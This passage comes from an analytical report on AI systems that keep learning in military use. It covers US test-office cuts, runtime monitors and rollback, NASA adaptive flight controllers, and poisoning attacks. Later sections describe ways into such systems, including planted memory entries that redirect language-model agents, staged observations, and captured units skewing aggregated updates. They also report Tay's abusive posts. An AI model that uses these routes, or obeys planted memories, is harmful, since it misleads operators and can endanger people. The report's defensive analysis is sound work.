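The office that issued the manual has since lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which had 126 authorised civilian positions, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memo described some of the office's work as redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons.

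In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the effects. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some of those removed had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding.

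Staff told the GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, often outside their expertise, and pointed to a particular gap in electronic warfare. That is also the field with the strongest case for learning during a mission. The GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons with undocumented faults more likely to reach units, but it did not identify a case of this happening.

Hegseth has argued that the Pentagon should accept more risk in acquiring weapons to reduce risk in operations. This argument has some force for AI updates, since models become outdated while they wait for approval, but fewer testers would let more harmful updates through.

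The GAO had also made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for improving the Pentagon's test policies, which did not consistently include practices such as involving testers early. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics of the staff cuts wrote in a letter of 12 August 2026 that the Pentagon and the armed services had not addressed any of the recommendations (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

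On 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual test reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from scattered details. The concern is plausible, but the restriction also makes it harder for the public to find out whether a learning system passed its tests.

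### What remains unspecified for on-board learning

The manual requires a plan to include how often a model trains, but does not define which changes to a continuously learning model count as a new version for testing. A sonar recogniser that retrains every ten pictures goes through 1,000 versions in 10,000 pictures. A team could test each version automatically, test the last one after every mission, or limit how far the model may move from its approved version before it must stop learning. These options differ in how long they leave an untested model in use.

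The guidance also does not specify how many lifetimes a learning process must be tested on, or how long or varied they must be. A reasonable plan would include gradual and sudden changes of terrain, long periods with only one kind of data, wrong labels, interrupted updates and a return to the original conditions. It would state the largest acceptable loss for each skill and apply that limit to the worst lifetimes as well as the average. Approval could then cover only the number of updates and the range of conditions that the team had tested.

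Checking on the vehicle whether an update has made the system forget anything requires stored examples, which no longer provide an independent test if the system also trains on them. An opponent could also capture them, as with stored replay examples. The team could keep a small test set on board for quick checks and a larger one at base, but it would then have to decide how long the vehicle may operate after passing only the smaller test.

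## Monitoring and limiting a system while it learns

A system that learns during a mission creates new versions of itself that nobody can test in advance, so a team needs safeguards that work during operation. These detect unfamiliar inputs, estimate accuracy without labels, restrict what the learner may change, override unsafe actions, freeze learning and, if necessary, roll the system back to an earlier version.

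A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system as it operates and can warn, restrict or stop it. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) defines runtime monitoring as observing a system's current state and determining whether it meets specifications set in advance. A monitor can therefore check an aircraft's speed or a network's confidence, but not a requirement that nobody has worked out how to measure.

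### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Most recognisers choose among the categories they were trained on, so a label of "rock" does not show whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. Engineers often add an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. An autoencoder trained on the same pictures as the recogniser will usually rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a sign of distribution shift.

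Engineers have to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. If they choose a threshold that 1% of familiar pictures exceed, a vehicle that takes 10,000 pictures of familiar seabed will raise about 100 false alarms. The monitor could instead raise an alarm only when at least five pictures in a batch of 100 exceed the threshold. If the pictures are independent, this happens in about 0.3% of batches on familiar seabed, and in about 98% of batches on new seabed where one picture in ten exceeds the threshold. Successive sonar pictures often show the same stretch of seabed, so the actual false-alarm rate would be higher.

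An autoencoder measures how unusual a picture looks, not whether the recogniser gets it wrong, so it may flag a change in brightness that does not affect recognition and miss a new mine that looks like a familiar rock.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

At sea, nobody supplies the correct answers, so the monitor can't count mistakes, but it can estimate accuracy from the recogniser's confidence. Suppose that on labelled test pictures the recogniser was right 95% of the time when its confidence was above 0.9, and 60% of the time otherwise. If 70% of today's pictures score above 0.9, its estimated accuracy today is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or 84.5%.

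Estimating accuracy from confidence works only while a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy. If the recogniser scores every picture on a new seabed above 0.9 but gets half of them wrong, the estimated accuracy will be 95% and the true accuracy 50%. If the recogniser trains on its own labels, the estimate may rise as the model deteriorates. A small labelled test set on board helps reveal forgetting, but it contains no examples from the new seabed.

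### The US Navy's framework for carrier decks

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that combined several of these safeguards at a US Navy research centre in Lakehurst, New Jersey. The team wanted to track aircraft automatically on the decks of carriers and amphibious assault ships. O'Shea's slides on the project, *A Framework for Certification of Continuous Learning Systems* (2022), note that lighting and weather vary on deck.

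The framework uses an ensemble of small networks, each trained to classify pictures from a different range of conditions. Each network returns an answer with a set of trust scores. These include the gap between its two most probable answers, whether the most similar training pictures have the same label, and how well an autoencoder rebuilds the picture. A manager network weighs the answers by their trust scores. If no answer is trustworthy enough, it sets the picture aside for retraining.

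A shift detector, also an autoencoder, compares incoming pictures with the original data. A runtime monitor checks the trust scores against the system's requirements and uses a stored test set to check for forgetting. The monitor can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

Each network in the ensemble has two sets of weights. The active set keeps learning, while the reserve set stays the same until the software replaces it with the active one. The software may do so only if all three of these conditions hold:

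1. A human supervisor has approved the replacement, or someone has switched off the requirement for approval.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and a setting for maximising performance is on.

When approval is required and maximising is off, the software replaces its weights only if the current ones are failing and a person agrees. Reversing both settings lets it replace them whenever a new set scores slightly higher, even by chance. The only protection is then the standards in condition 2, which the software can check on live pictures only through trust scores, because it can't measure accuracy there. If both sets of weights fail the standards, the software keeps the current set, and the monitor has to warn the crew or shut the system down.

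Goodman and colleagues tested the framework on small synthetic pictures of digits, not on deck footage, and rotated the digits to imitate changing conditions. One network, trained on just 80 pictures of digits turned by 0 to 10 degrees, classified every test picture correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Guessing would score about 10%. The perfect score after so little training suggests that the task was easy. The autoencoders' errors grew as the digits turned further from their training angles, so shift detection worked on this data.

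In the main test, the ensemble trained on digits at angles of 0 to 20 degrees and then received streams of digits at increasing angles. Retraining made no significant difference on a stream the paper calls quickly changing, in which the angle rose by 10 degrees a step. On a stream it calls slowly changing, in which the angle rose by 5 to 20 degrees a step, retraining kept accuracy higher well outside the original range, as long as the software replaced old training data quickly.

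The labels "slow" and "fast" do not fit the numbers. If every step from 5 to 20 degrees was equally likely, the "slow" stream moved 12.5 degrees a step on average, faster than the "fast" one. The speed of change therefore does not explain why retraining failed on one stream and helped on the other. The team averaged only three runs of each, so chance may have contributed. A navy could not use these results to decide how fast a change the framework can handle.

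The monitor's result is more encouraging. On the stream where retraining helped, the monitor used low confidence alone, without labels, to raise an alert for both the version that did not learn and the version that replaced old data slowly. But the paper reports only that confidence and accuracy were correlated, not how often the monitor missed a failure.

The framework also includes a predictor, which would simulate future conditions, and a certifier, which would estimate from those simulations when the system is likely to fail. These are the parts that could help a commander judge how long the system can safely keep learning. Goodman and colleagues left tests of both to future work, so the framework can't yet support that decision.

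Another weakness is that the software adds its confidently labelled pictures to the networks' training data. If a team also retrained the shift detector on this data, the detector would miss slow drift in the pictures. Keeping a fixed copy of the original detector would avoid this.

### Restricting what the learner may change

A designer can limit the damage from a bad update by giving the learner control over only part of the system's behaviour. In an aircraft, a fixed controller can calculate the main command and the learner can add a correction within set limits:

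u = u_fixed + u_learned, with −m ≤ u_learned ≤ m.

If the fixed controller moves a tail surface by 10 degrees and the learner can change that by at most m = 3 degrees, the final movement will be between 7 and 13 degrees whatever the learner does. A small m makes the system safer but may prevent the learner from correcting enough for serious damage.

Restricting how on-board learning can change a recogniser's answers gives more assurance than limiting how far its weights may move, because a tiny change in the weights can turn a score of 0.51 into 0.49 and reverse the answer. For example, a mine recogniser's on-board learning could add objects to the list for inspection but never remove one that the approved model had flagged. The unit would inspect more rocks, but a bad update couldn't hide a mine that the approved model would have found. For a system that proposes targets, the rule should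 be reversed, so that on-board learning can withdraw a proposal but not make a new one.

### Overriding unsafe actions

Some safeguards work even if the learner is completely wrong. One is a simple, fixed backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. While the learned controller is running, a switch checks the vehicle's state and transfers control to the backup before the vehicle reaches a state from which the backup can't recover.

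Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres and is descending at 20 metres a second. If the backup can slow the descent by 10 metres a second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 10), or 20 metres, to level off. A half-second delay in switching adds 10 metres, so the switch has to start by the time the drone is down to 130 metres.

The switch can work regardless of why the learner is descending, but only if the height and speed readings are correct and the drone can still pull up as hard as the engineers assumed. Damage to the tail may make that assumption false, yet coping with damage is one of the main reasons to use a learning controller.

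A control barrier function can make smaller corrections, without taking control away from the learner. Engineers define a number h(x), calculated from the vehicle's state x, that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit of safety. A filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, the vehicle may approach the limit quickly. As h shrinks, it has to approach more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not go any further. Even if the vehicle always approaches as fast as the rule allows, h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which gets closer to zero but never reaches it.

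For example, a ground vehicle must stay at least 10 metres from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = d − 10. Driving straight at the wall at speed v makes h fall at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v, and the rule becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.2 per second, the limits are:

| Distance from wall | h | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 | 8 m/s |
| 30 m | 20 | 4 m/s |
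| 20 m | 10 | 2 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 | 0 m/s |

The filter does not change the learner's command of 7 metres a second at 50 metres, but reduces it to 4 metres a second at 30 metres.

The guarantee holds only if the vehicle can brake as quickly as the limit falls. In this example it has to slow by at most 1.6 metres a second every second, which is gentle braking. With α = 1, the rule would allow 40 metres a second at 50 metres from the wall, and the vehicle would have to brake at about four times the force of gravity. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a smaller α or by including the stopping distance in h. They also have to allow for errors in the measured distance and for anything that pushes the vehicle, such as wind or a current. If the learner also estimates how well the brakes work, the guarantee again depends on the learner being right.

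Barrier functions and backup controllers suit limits that engineers can calculate from sensor readings, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle or an aircraft's flight envelope (the range of speeds and angles within which it can fly safely). They can keep a drone 500 metres from a hospital if someone has entered the hospital's position, but they can't detect a hospital that is missing from the map.

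They also cannot express whether an object is a lawful target, so a drone could stay within its flight envelope while attacking an ambulance. Whether a target is lawful depends on facts such as how people are using a building, whether a soldier is trying to surrender and how much harm an attack would do to civilians nearby. An engineer could set h to a recogniser's confidence that an object is a tank, minus 0.95, but the filter would then enforce the recogniser's classification even when it was wrong.

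### Freezing and rolling back

Freezing stops a system from learning but leaves its latest version running. The monitor should freeze learning when the feedback becomes unreliable, for instance after a sensor fault, or when the learner reaches one of its limits. Unfamiliar conditions are harder to handle because the system most needs to learn then, but its learning is also least predictable. One compromise is to train a separate copy on the new conditions while the approved version stays in control.

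If the latest version is faulty, freezing it preserves the fault, so the system has to roll back to an earlier version. Engineers need to restore everything that learning has changed, including stored skills, training data, alarm thresholds and the monitor's settings. Restoring only the weights could leave an old network working with a memory it was never tested with. In the Navy framework, the reserve weights give some protection, but once the software overwrites them with the active set, the earlier version is gone unless the team has kept another copy.

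When a check fails, the system must also work out which earlier version to restore. Suppose a system that looks for mines in sonar pictures updates itself every ten pictures and runs its stored test set every 500. Any of the last 50 updates could have introduced the fault, so the system should return to the version that passed the previous check. It should then run that version on the 500 pictures taken since, because the faulty versions may have missed mines in them.

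Rollback is riskier in a moving vehicle. If a learned correction of 3 degrees is holding a damaged aircraft level, removing it suddenly will pitch the aircraft up or down. If there is time, the software can fade the correction out over a few seconds. The older version may also be unsuited to the conditions that prompted the learning. A vehicle that rolls back on unfamiliar terrain should therefore slow down, ask an operator for help or return to terrain where the older version passed its tests.

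### The X-15 accident

Adaptive flight controllers have the longest operational record of any systems that change their own behaviour in use. They mostly adjust a few numbers to suit current conditions rather than build up lasting skills, so they are not continual learners in the full sense. But their failures show what kinds of limits a learning system needs.

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had little effect in the thin air there but became effective again as it descended. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller that adjusted the gain, which sets how far the surfaces move to correct a given error. The controller raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the controller was highly reliable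 over 65 flights and handled re-entry better than the fixed controllers on the other two aircraft.

The method had a known weakness. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillations that triggered the controller to lower the gain. The gain then rose too far, and the control surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move. On two earlier flights this had briefly left the pilot unable to control the aircraft's roll.

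On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* traces the accident to the motor of an experiment on the wing, which caused electrical arcing at about 90,000 feet and disrupted the aircraft's electronics. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin. It came out of the spin, but its adaptive controller began to oscillate seven seconds later, and the aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

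Accounts of the X-15 crash differ on how much the controller was to blame. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* cites a NASA report that attributed the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Barshi and colleagues agree that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft, but they also blame the untested experiment and ground staff who saw signs of trouble and did not abort the flight. Their broader account is more convincing because the controller did not cause the spin, although it did take away the chance of recovery.

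Adams could have switched the adaptive controller off, which would probably have prevented the oscillations. He was supposed to do so when he took manual control, but the evidence suggests that he forgot while dealing with several other faults. An off switch is weak protection if it depends on an overloaded person remembering to use it. A monitor that detected the oscillations could have switched the controller off automatically, but this would have worked only if the remaining controls were enough to recover the aircraft.

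*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This is only partly reassuring, because few crewed vehicles have used adaptive control. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), hard lessons about the trade-off between stability and performance led researchers to concentrate on adaptive controllers that were stable by design.

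### NASA's learning controllers

In 2006 NASA used a modified F-15 fighter to test a neural network that adjusted its weights during flight. Engineers froze one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). When the pilot pulled back on the stick, the nose rose with only half the usual force and the aircraft also rolled. The network was supposed to learn to compensate.

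The engineers capped the size of the learning network's weights. They also gave the network a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignored, so that it would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. The network ran on its own processor, while separate flight-critical computers held the safety monitors. Bosworth later reported that the safety system disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

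These limits kept the tests safe but did not make the learner helpful. Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that, with the tail surface frozen, the average rating was 4 without learning and 5 with it. One pilot's rating worsened from 4 to 7. The researchers caution that the ratings were too few for a firm conclusion, but the flight data also showed that learning made the pilot and aircraft prone to oscillate against each other.

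The cause was a feedback loop in the design. One of the network's inputs was the ordinary controller's correction, which the software calculated from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input kept growing. A delay of about a twentieth of a second between the network and the flight computer added errors that learning could not remove. The growing weight made the aircraft oscillate, which increased the error and made the weight grow faster.

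A mathematical proof had guaranteed that the errors and weights would stay within bounds, but not that the bounds were narrow enough for a pilot to fly well. Engineers had also sized the dead zones using a healthy aircraft, so when a tail surface froze, the dead zones sometimes blocked learning that the aircraft needed. Burken and colleagues removed the troublesome input, simplified the dead zones and added a term that shrinks the weights over time. They report that the new version handled frozen surfaces significantly better than either the old version or a system without learning.

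For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA used a more modest design that adds an adaptive part to a fixed controller. This part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended path and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 tests, an F/A-18 fighter imitated the rocket's motion on more than 100 trajectories (NASA, 2015). Jeb Orr, an engineer who worked on the X-15 review, warned that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the X-15's oscillation, which his team explained with an older mathematical method.

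### Learning Introspective Control

DARPA announced the Learning Introspective Control programme (LINC) in August 2021. Its manager, John-Francis Mergen, said that military vehicles are modified in ways their designers could not have anticipated, and that these modifications change the vehicles' safe operating limits. DARPA's *LINC* describes software that compares a vehicle's measured behaviour with a learned model of how it should behave. If the difference might threaten stability or control, the software changes the control law and notifies the operator. The programme covers ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots.

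In tests on Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories, a robot with damaged treads used its body as a sail to help it up a slope. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) calls such behaviour a pleasant surprise. The adaptation is impressive, but a test team that did not expect the manoeuvre could not have checked it beforehand. This is a good reason to set limits on tilt and speed that the learner can't change.

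The latest published results come from a demonstration with uncrewed boats in late 2025. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, and two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a 1.5-metre boat hold position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. The hazards included wind, a failed thruster and simulated suction between the hulls. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* gives recovery times for both AI modes.

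| Control mode | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator alone | 63% | – |
| AI assists the operator | 82% | 34% |
| AI steers to the operator's settings | 94% | 61% |

These are the company's own figures, and its announcement does not give the number of runs or operators. Even in the best mode, the boat spent 6% of the time outside the safe zone, and with full-sized ships that could mean a collision. Most importantly, the comparison was with manual steering, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from learning. An ordinary autopilot with fixed settings might also hold position better than a person, so a test of the learning would need to include one, under the same wind and thruster failures.

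## Protecting the learning process from deliberate manipulation

The hazards in the boat tests were accidental and came from weather and machinery. In war, an opponent may also manipulate what a system experiences so that it learns something false. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for deliberately corrupting the data, feedback or updates from which a system learns.

An opponent who deceives a model that learns in the field can keep benefiting after the deception ends. Suppose a crew hangs a patterned net over a rocket launcher and a drone's recogniser labels it a farm shed. A fixed recogniser would work as well as before once the crew removed the net. But if the drone trained on its wrong answer, it might go on mistaking uncovered launchers for sheds for weeks, and it could pass the error to other drones.

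A trick that fools a fixed model, such as a camouflage net, will keep working until engineers replace the model, whereas a learning system might learn to detect what is under the net. Poisoning is also harder to target than direct deception, because the opponent has to guess which observations the system will train on and what it will learn from them. But an opponent can still deceive a learning system directly, so learning adds a way to attack the system without removing the existing one.

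### Four routes into a learning system

| Route | Access the opponent needs | Sign it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Staged observations | The area where the system operates, but not the system itself | Odd examples bunched in one place or period, or sensors that disagree |
| Corrupted labels or feedback | A person, account or tool that supplies labels, or a way to fake the reaction the system measures | One reviewer who often disagrees with the others, or feedback that later evidence contradicts |
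| Hostile updates from a captured unit | A captured vehicle or its access keys | A gap in contact, then updates unlike those of nearby units |
| Planted memory entries | Any text that a language-model agent reads and may save | An entry that came from outside, or behaviour that changes when the agent retrieves it |

Staged observations are the hardest to rule out. If an opponent scatters harmless objects that resemble its mines, inspectors will correctly label them harmless, and the recogniser may learn from these genuine pictures to ignore the real mines. A careful opponent can also avoid most of the signs in the table, for example by spreading the objects out or keeping a captured unit's updates within the normal range.

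### Experiments on continual learners

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who could alter the data in one round of training but knew nothing about the model or the other rounds. A network learned ten categories of small pictures, two per round, using distillation to retain what it had learned earlier. In the third round, the attacker applied an ordinary distortion, such as blur, to every picture in one of that round's two categories. The table gives the network's final accuracy on the categories the attacker did not touch, along with that of a network trained on all ten categories together.

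| Training | Categories | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round after another | Learned before the attack | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| One round after another | Learned after the attack | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| All together | Same as "before" | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| All together | Same as "after" | 92.4% | 92.7% |

Because the network learned in sequence, the damage spread to categories whose data were clean. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the network learned to tell the two categories apart by the blur instead of their real features, and that this hampered later learning. The effect was smaller on a set of 100 categories, where overall accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

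The attack did much less harm when it distorted 80% of the pictures in the affected categories than when it distorted all of them. Replaying stored clean examples also weakened it, by making each round more like training on all the data at once. A team that uses replay and mixes data from several units into every round therefore already has some protection.

An attacker may also try to stop a system from learning something it has not yet encountered. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) ran 4,480 simulations of six such attacks on three continual-learning methods. The simplest attack gave every picture in one training round the label of a category that the network would learn later. Accuracy on that category fell by up to 62% for handwritten digits and up to 40% for colour pictures, even though that category's own training data were clean.

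Subtler attacks, which altered pictures too slightly for a person to notice, were less dependable. They cut accuracy on a new category to nearly zero when they altered that category's own data, but when they altered data from an earlier round, accuracy on the later category sometimes fell and sometimes rose. The attacker also needed the model itself or a close copy. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most alarming case, an invisible change that blocks future learning.

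In both papers, the attacker controls all or most of a training round. That is unlikely at a central facility that mixes footage from hundreds of flights, but more plausible on a vehicle that retrains every ten pictures, as de Bodinat and colleagues' simulated sonar did. Someone who arranged the objects on a short stretch of seabed could influence all ten pictures. Frequent small updates therefore make poisoning easier, as well as making testing harder.

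An opponent who captures a vehicle could carry out attacks that require access to the model, but would have only the weights from the day of capture. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who knows the current model and its training data. This assumption helps find the worst case but probably overstates what most opponents know. The picture experiments also favored the attackers by letting them edit files directly. A staged scene has to survive distance, weather and sensor noise before it can affect training.

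### Experiments on agents with memory

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten language-model agents, which completed between 91% and 97% of their tasks when their memories were clean. When their memories were poisoned and they had no defence, their answers shifted towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases, so a good score on ordinary tasks did not show that an agent could resist poisoning. Entries from other agents or software tools did more harm than entries typed by users, so controlling who may talk to an agent is not enough to protect it.

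Earlier studies had reported even higher figures, with more than 95% of attempts placing an entry in memory and more than 70% changing the agent's behaviour on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that those tests were largely run in idealised settings. A military assistant on a closed network would be harder to reach than a public one, but it may still read intercepted messages, captured documents and news reports, all of which an opponent can write.

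### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known public case of harmful learning from users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It began to post abusive messages, and Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 posts, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 posts a minute, too many for people to review. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. The company did not explain how the attack worked, according to PCWorld, but many people believed that Tay learned phrases when users told it to repeat them. Users corrupted a public system within a day, but it is unclear how much of the abuse came from lasting learning and how much from repetition.

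More recent cases involve language models. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, cites a Microsoft report from February 2026 on the manipulation of AI memory for profit. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tried to make AI models reproduce propaganda, and reports that popular chatbots have cited the network's sites. These citations do not prove that the network corrupted the chatbots' training, because many chatbots also search the web.

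The public record contains no confirmed case of an opponent poisoning a fielded military AI system on the battlefield. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few of them learn in the field, a successful attack could look like an ordinary mistake, and an armed force that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

DARPA has a programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to test military systems against attacks of this kind. DARPA's *SABER* states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational risks remain largely unknown. The programme is building a red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan lasting about two years, with nine months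 of exercises on uncrewed ground vehicles and then a similar stage on drones. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told the magazine that testers had concentrated too much on the model and should also consider the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the communication links.

DARPA has awarded contracts to BAE Systems ($3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*) and Kitware ($4 million, according to the company). In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA promised to "test poisoned data pipelines" but did not guarantee that the defending team would retrain on the poisoned data. Without that retraining, the exercises can't show whether learning in the field makes an attack last.

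The planned exercises will probably reveal little about planted memories or hostile updates within a fleet, because they cover small recognition models, not language models, and bidders could assume that the vehicles operate independently. Developing defences is also outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share its findings with the defenders. The public documents contain plans and contracts but no test results. The results may never become public, since the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

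### Combining updates when some units may be hostile

Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average in federated learning with a rule that a few hostile units can't easily distort. Suppose ten vehicles each report a change to one weight. Nine report +1, and a captured one reports −20. The mean is

(9 × 1 − 20)/10 = −1.1,

so one vehicle has reversed the direction in which the shared model moves. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is still 1.

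The median fails if the opponent controls at least half of the vehicles. If four of the ten vehicles are captured and report −20, the median is still 1. With five captured, the two middle values are −20 and 1, so the median is −9.5. With six captured, the median is −20.

A single captured vehicle can stop the model from learning if the honest vehicles disagree. Suppose six vehicles on sand report +1 and four on rock report −1, so the median is 1. If an opponent captures a vehicle on sand and makes it report −1, the median falls to 0 and the model stops learning. No check for extreme values would catch this, because the hostile report matches four honest ones. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports that existing defences work well when units have similar data but become much weaker when their data differ. Military units spread over varied ground will usually have different data. *ByzFL* (2025), a software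 library for testing these defences, includes methods that reduce the variation among honest updates before combining them. This makes hostile updates easier to isolate, but it also blurs the local differences that the units were meant to share.

Taking the median can also fail when there is no opponent. If the vehicle that reported −20 is the only one to have met a new type of mine, its report is the most valuable of the ten, but taking the median discards it. The ten numbers are the same whether that vehicle was captured or met a new type of mine, so no rule based only on those numbers can distinguish the two cases.

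The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports before averaging, so engineers must explicitly choose how many to drop. If two of the ten vehicles report −20 and engineers drop one report from each end, the mean of the remaining eight is about −1.6. If they drop two from each end, it is 1. Engineers therefore have to guess how many vehicles are hostile. A low guess leaves hostile reports in the average, while a high one discards more honest experience. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) examines this choice ("Byzantine" is the researchers' term for hostile participants).

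A central server can avoid the guess if it has trusted test data. *FedGreed* (2025) scores the units' updates on such data and selects those that perform well. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that needs only an honest server and one honest unit. On three public image datasets, it outperformed the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and other robust rules against swapped labels, reversed updates and random noise.

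Those attacks damage the model broadly, so they show up on ordinary test data, but an update that taught the model to ignore one rare mine might still score well. The method also misses legitimate discoveries, because test data collected before a new mine appeared can't show that a unit has learned to recognise it.

### Limiting how far one update can move the model

Capping a unit's contribution is less drastic than discarding it. Suppose nine vehicles report +1 and a tenth reports −20. If the server limits every report to between −2 and +2, the average is (9 × 1 − 2)/10 = 0.7. The model keeps most of what the nine learned, and a genuine report of −20 still has some influence.

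But a captured vehicle can report −2 in every round, which lowers the weight by 0.2 each time, or by 10 over 50 rounds. The server therefore also needs to limit the model's total distance from the last approved version. Limits on weights reduce the opponent's influence but do not guarantee the model's behaviour.

### Recording where data came from

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from four countries, recommends signing training data cryptographically. A digital signature is a code that a device computes from the data with a secret key. If anyone alters a picture on its way to the facility, the code no longer matches. The guidance also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that changes go in a permanent log that people can add to but not rewrite. If a unit learns that an opponent captured a vehicle on Tuesday, engineers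 can use the log to find everything that vehicle has sent since.

A valid signature shows which device recorded an image and that nobody has changed it, but it does not show that the scene was genuine. Images of staged objects still get valid signatures, and a captured vehicle can keep signing until someone revokes its key. The guidance advises using authoritative sources as far as possible. This suits purchased data better than field data, because the system also has to learn how the opponent behaves.

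When an agent rewrites its memories, their origins become harder to track. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three ways in which untrusted text can come to look trustworthy: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker arranges for other sources to confirm it. Louck proposes tying an entry's authority to its original source, however often the agent rewrites it. A planning assistant built this way could include a claim from an intercepted message when preparing a briefing, but could not change a convoy's route because of it.

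### Waiting and testing before learning

Delay gives a team time to find out that something is wrong. Another vehicle may survey the same seabed, divers may recover the object, or the unit may discover that a vehicle is missing. If nobody uses the time to check, the delay only makes the model older, which loses d points per week in the earlier update formula.

A jammer can't wait a week for analysts to review an improvised signal, but it could use the signal during the flight and add it to its permanent library only after they have examined the recording. An opponent who faked a reaction to the signal would then mislead only one aircraft on one flight.

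Before accepting an update, the team should test it on reference data from a source the opponent could not have influenced. Teams often set aside part of each new batch for testing, but Pawlak and colleagues found that this conceals an attack, because the test pictures carry the same distortion as the training pictures. The poisoned model did reasonably well on those pictures and much worse on clean ones. An older, protected test set would reveal damage to existing skills, but it would not show that the model had learned something false about an object missing from the set.

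### Quarantine and the loss of novelty

Pawlak and colleagues also tried to detect poisoned training rounds by measuring how each one changed the network's internal responses. Their software saves the model before each round and, if the change looks suspicious, restores the saved version and skips the round. It caught 80% of the simpler attacks and 60% of those that distorted only half the categories.

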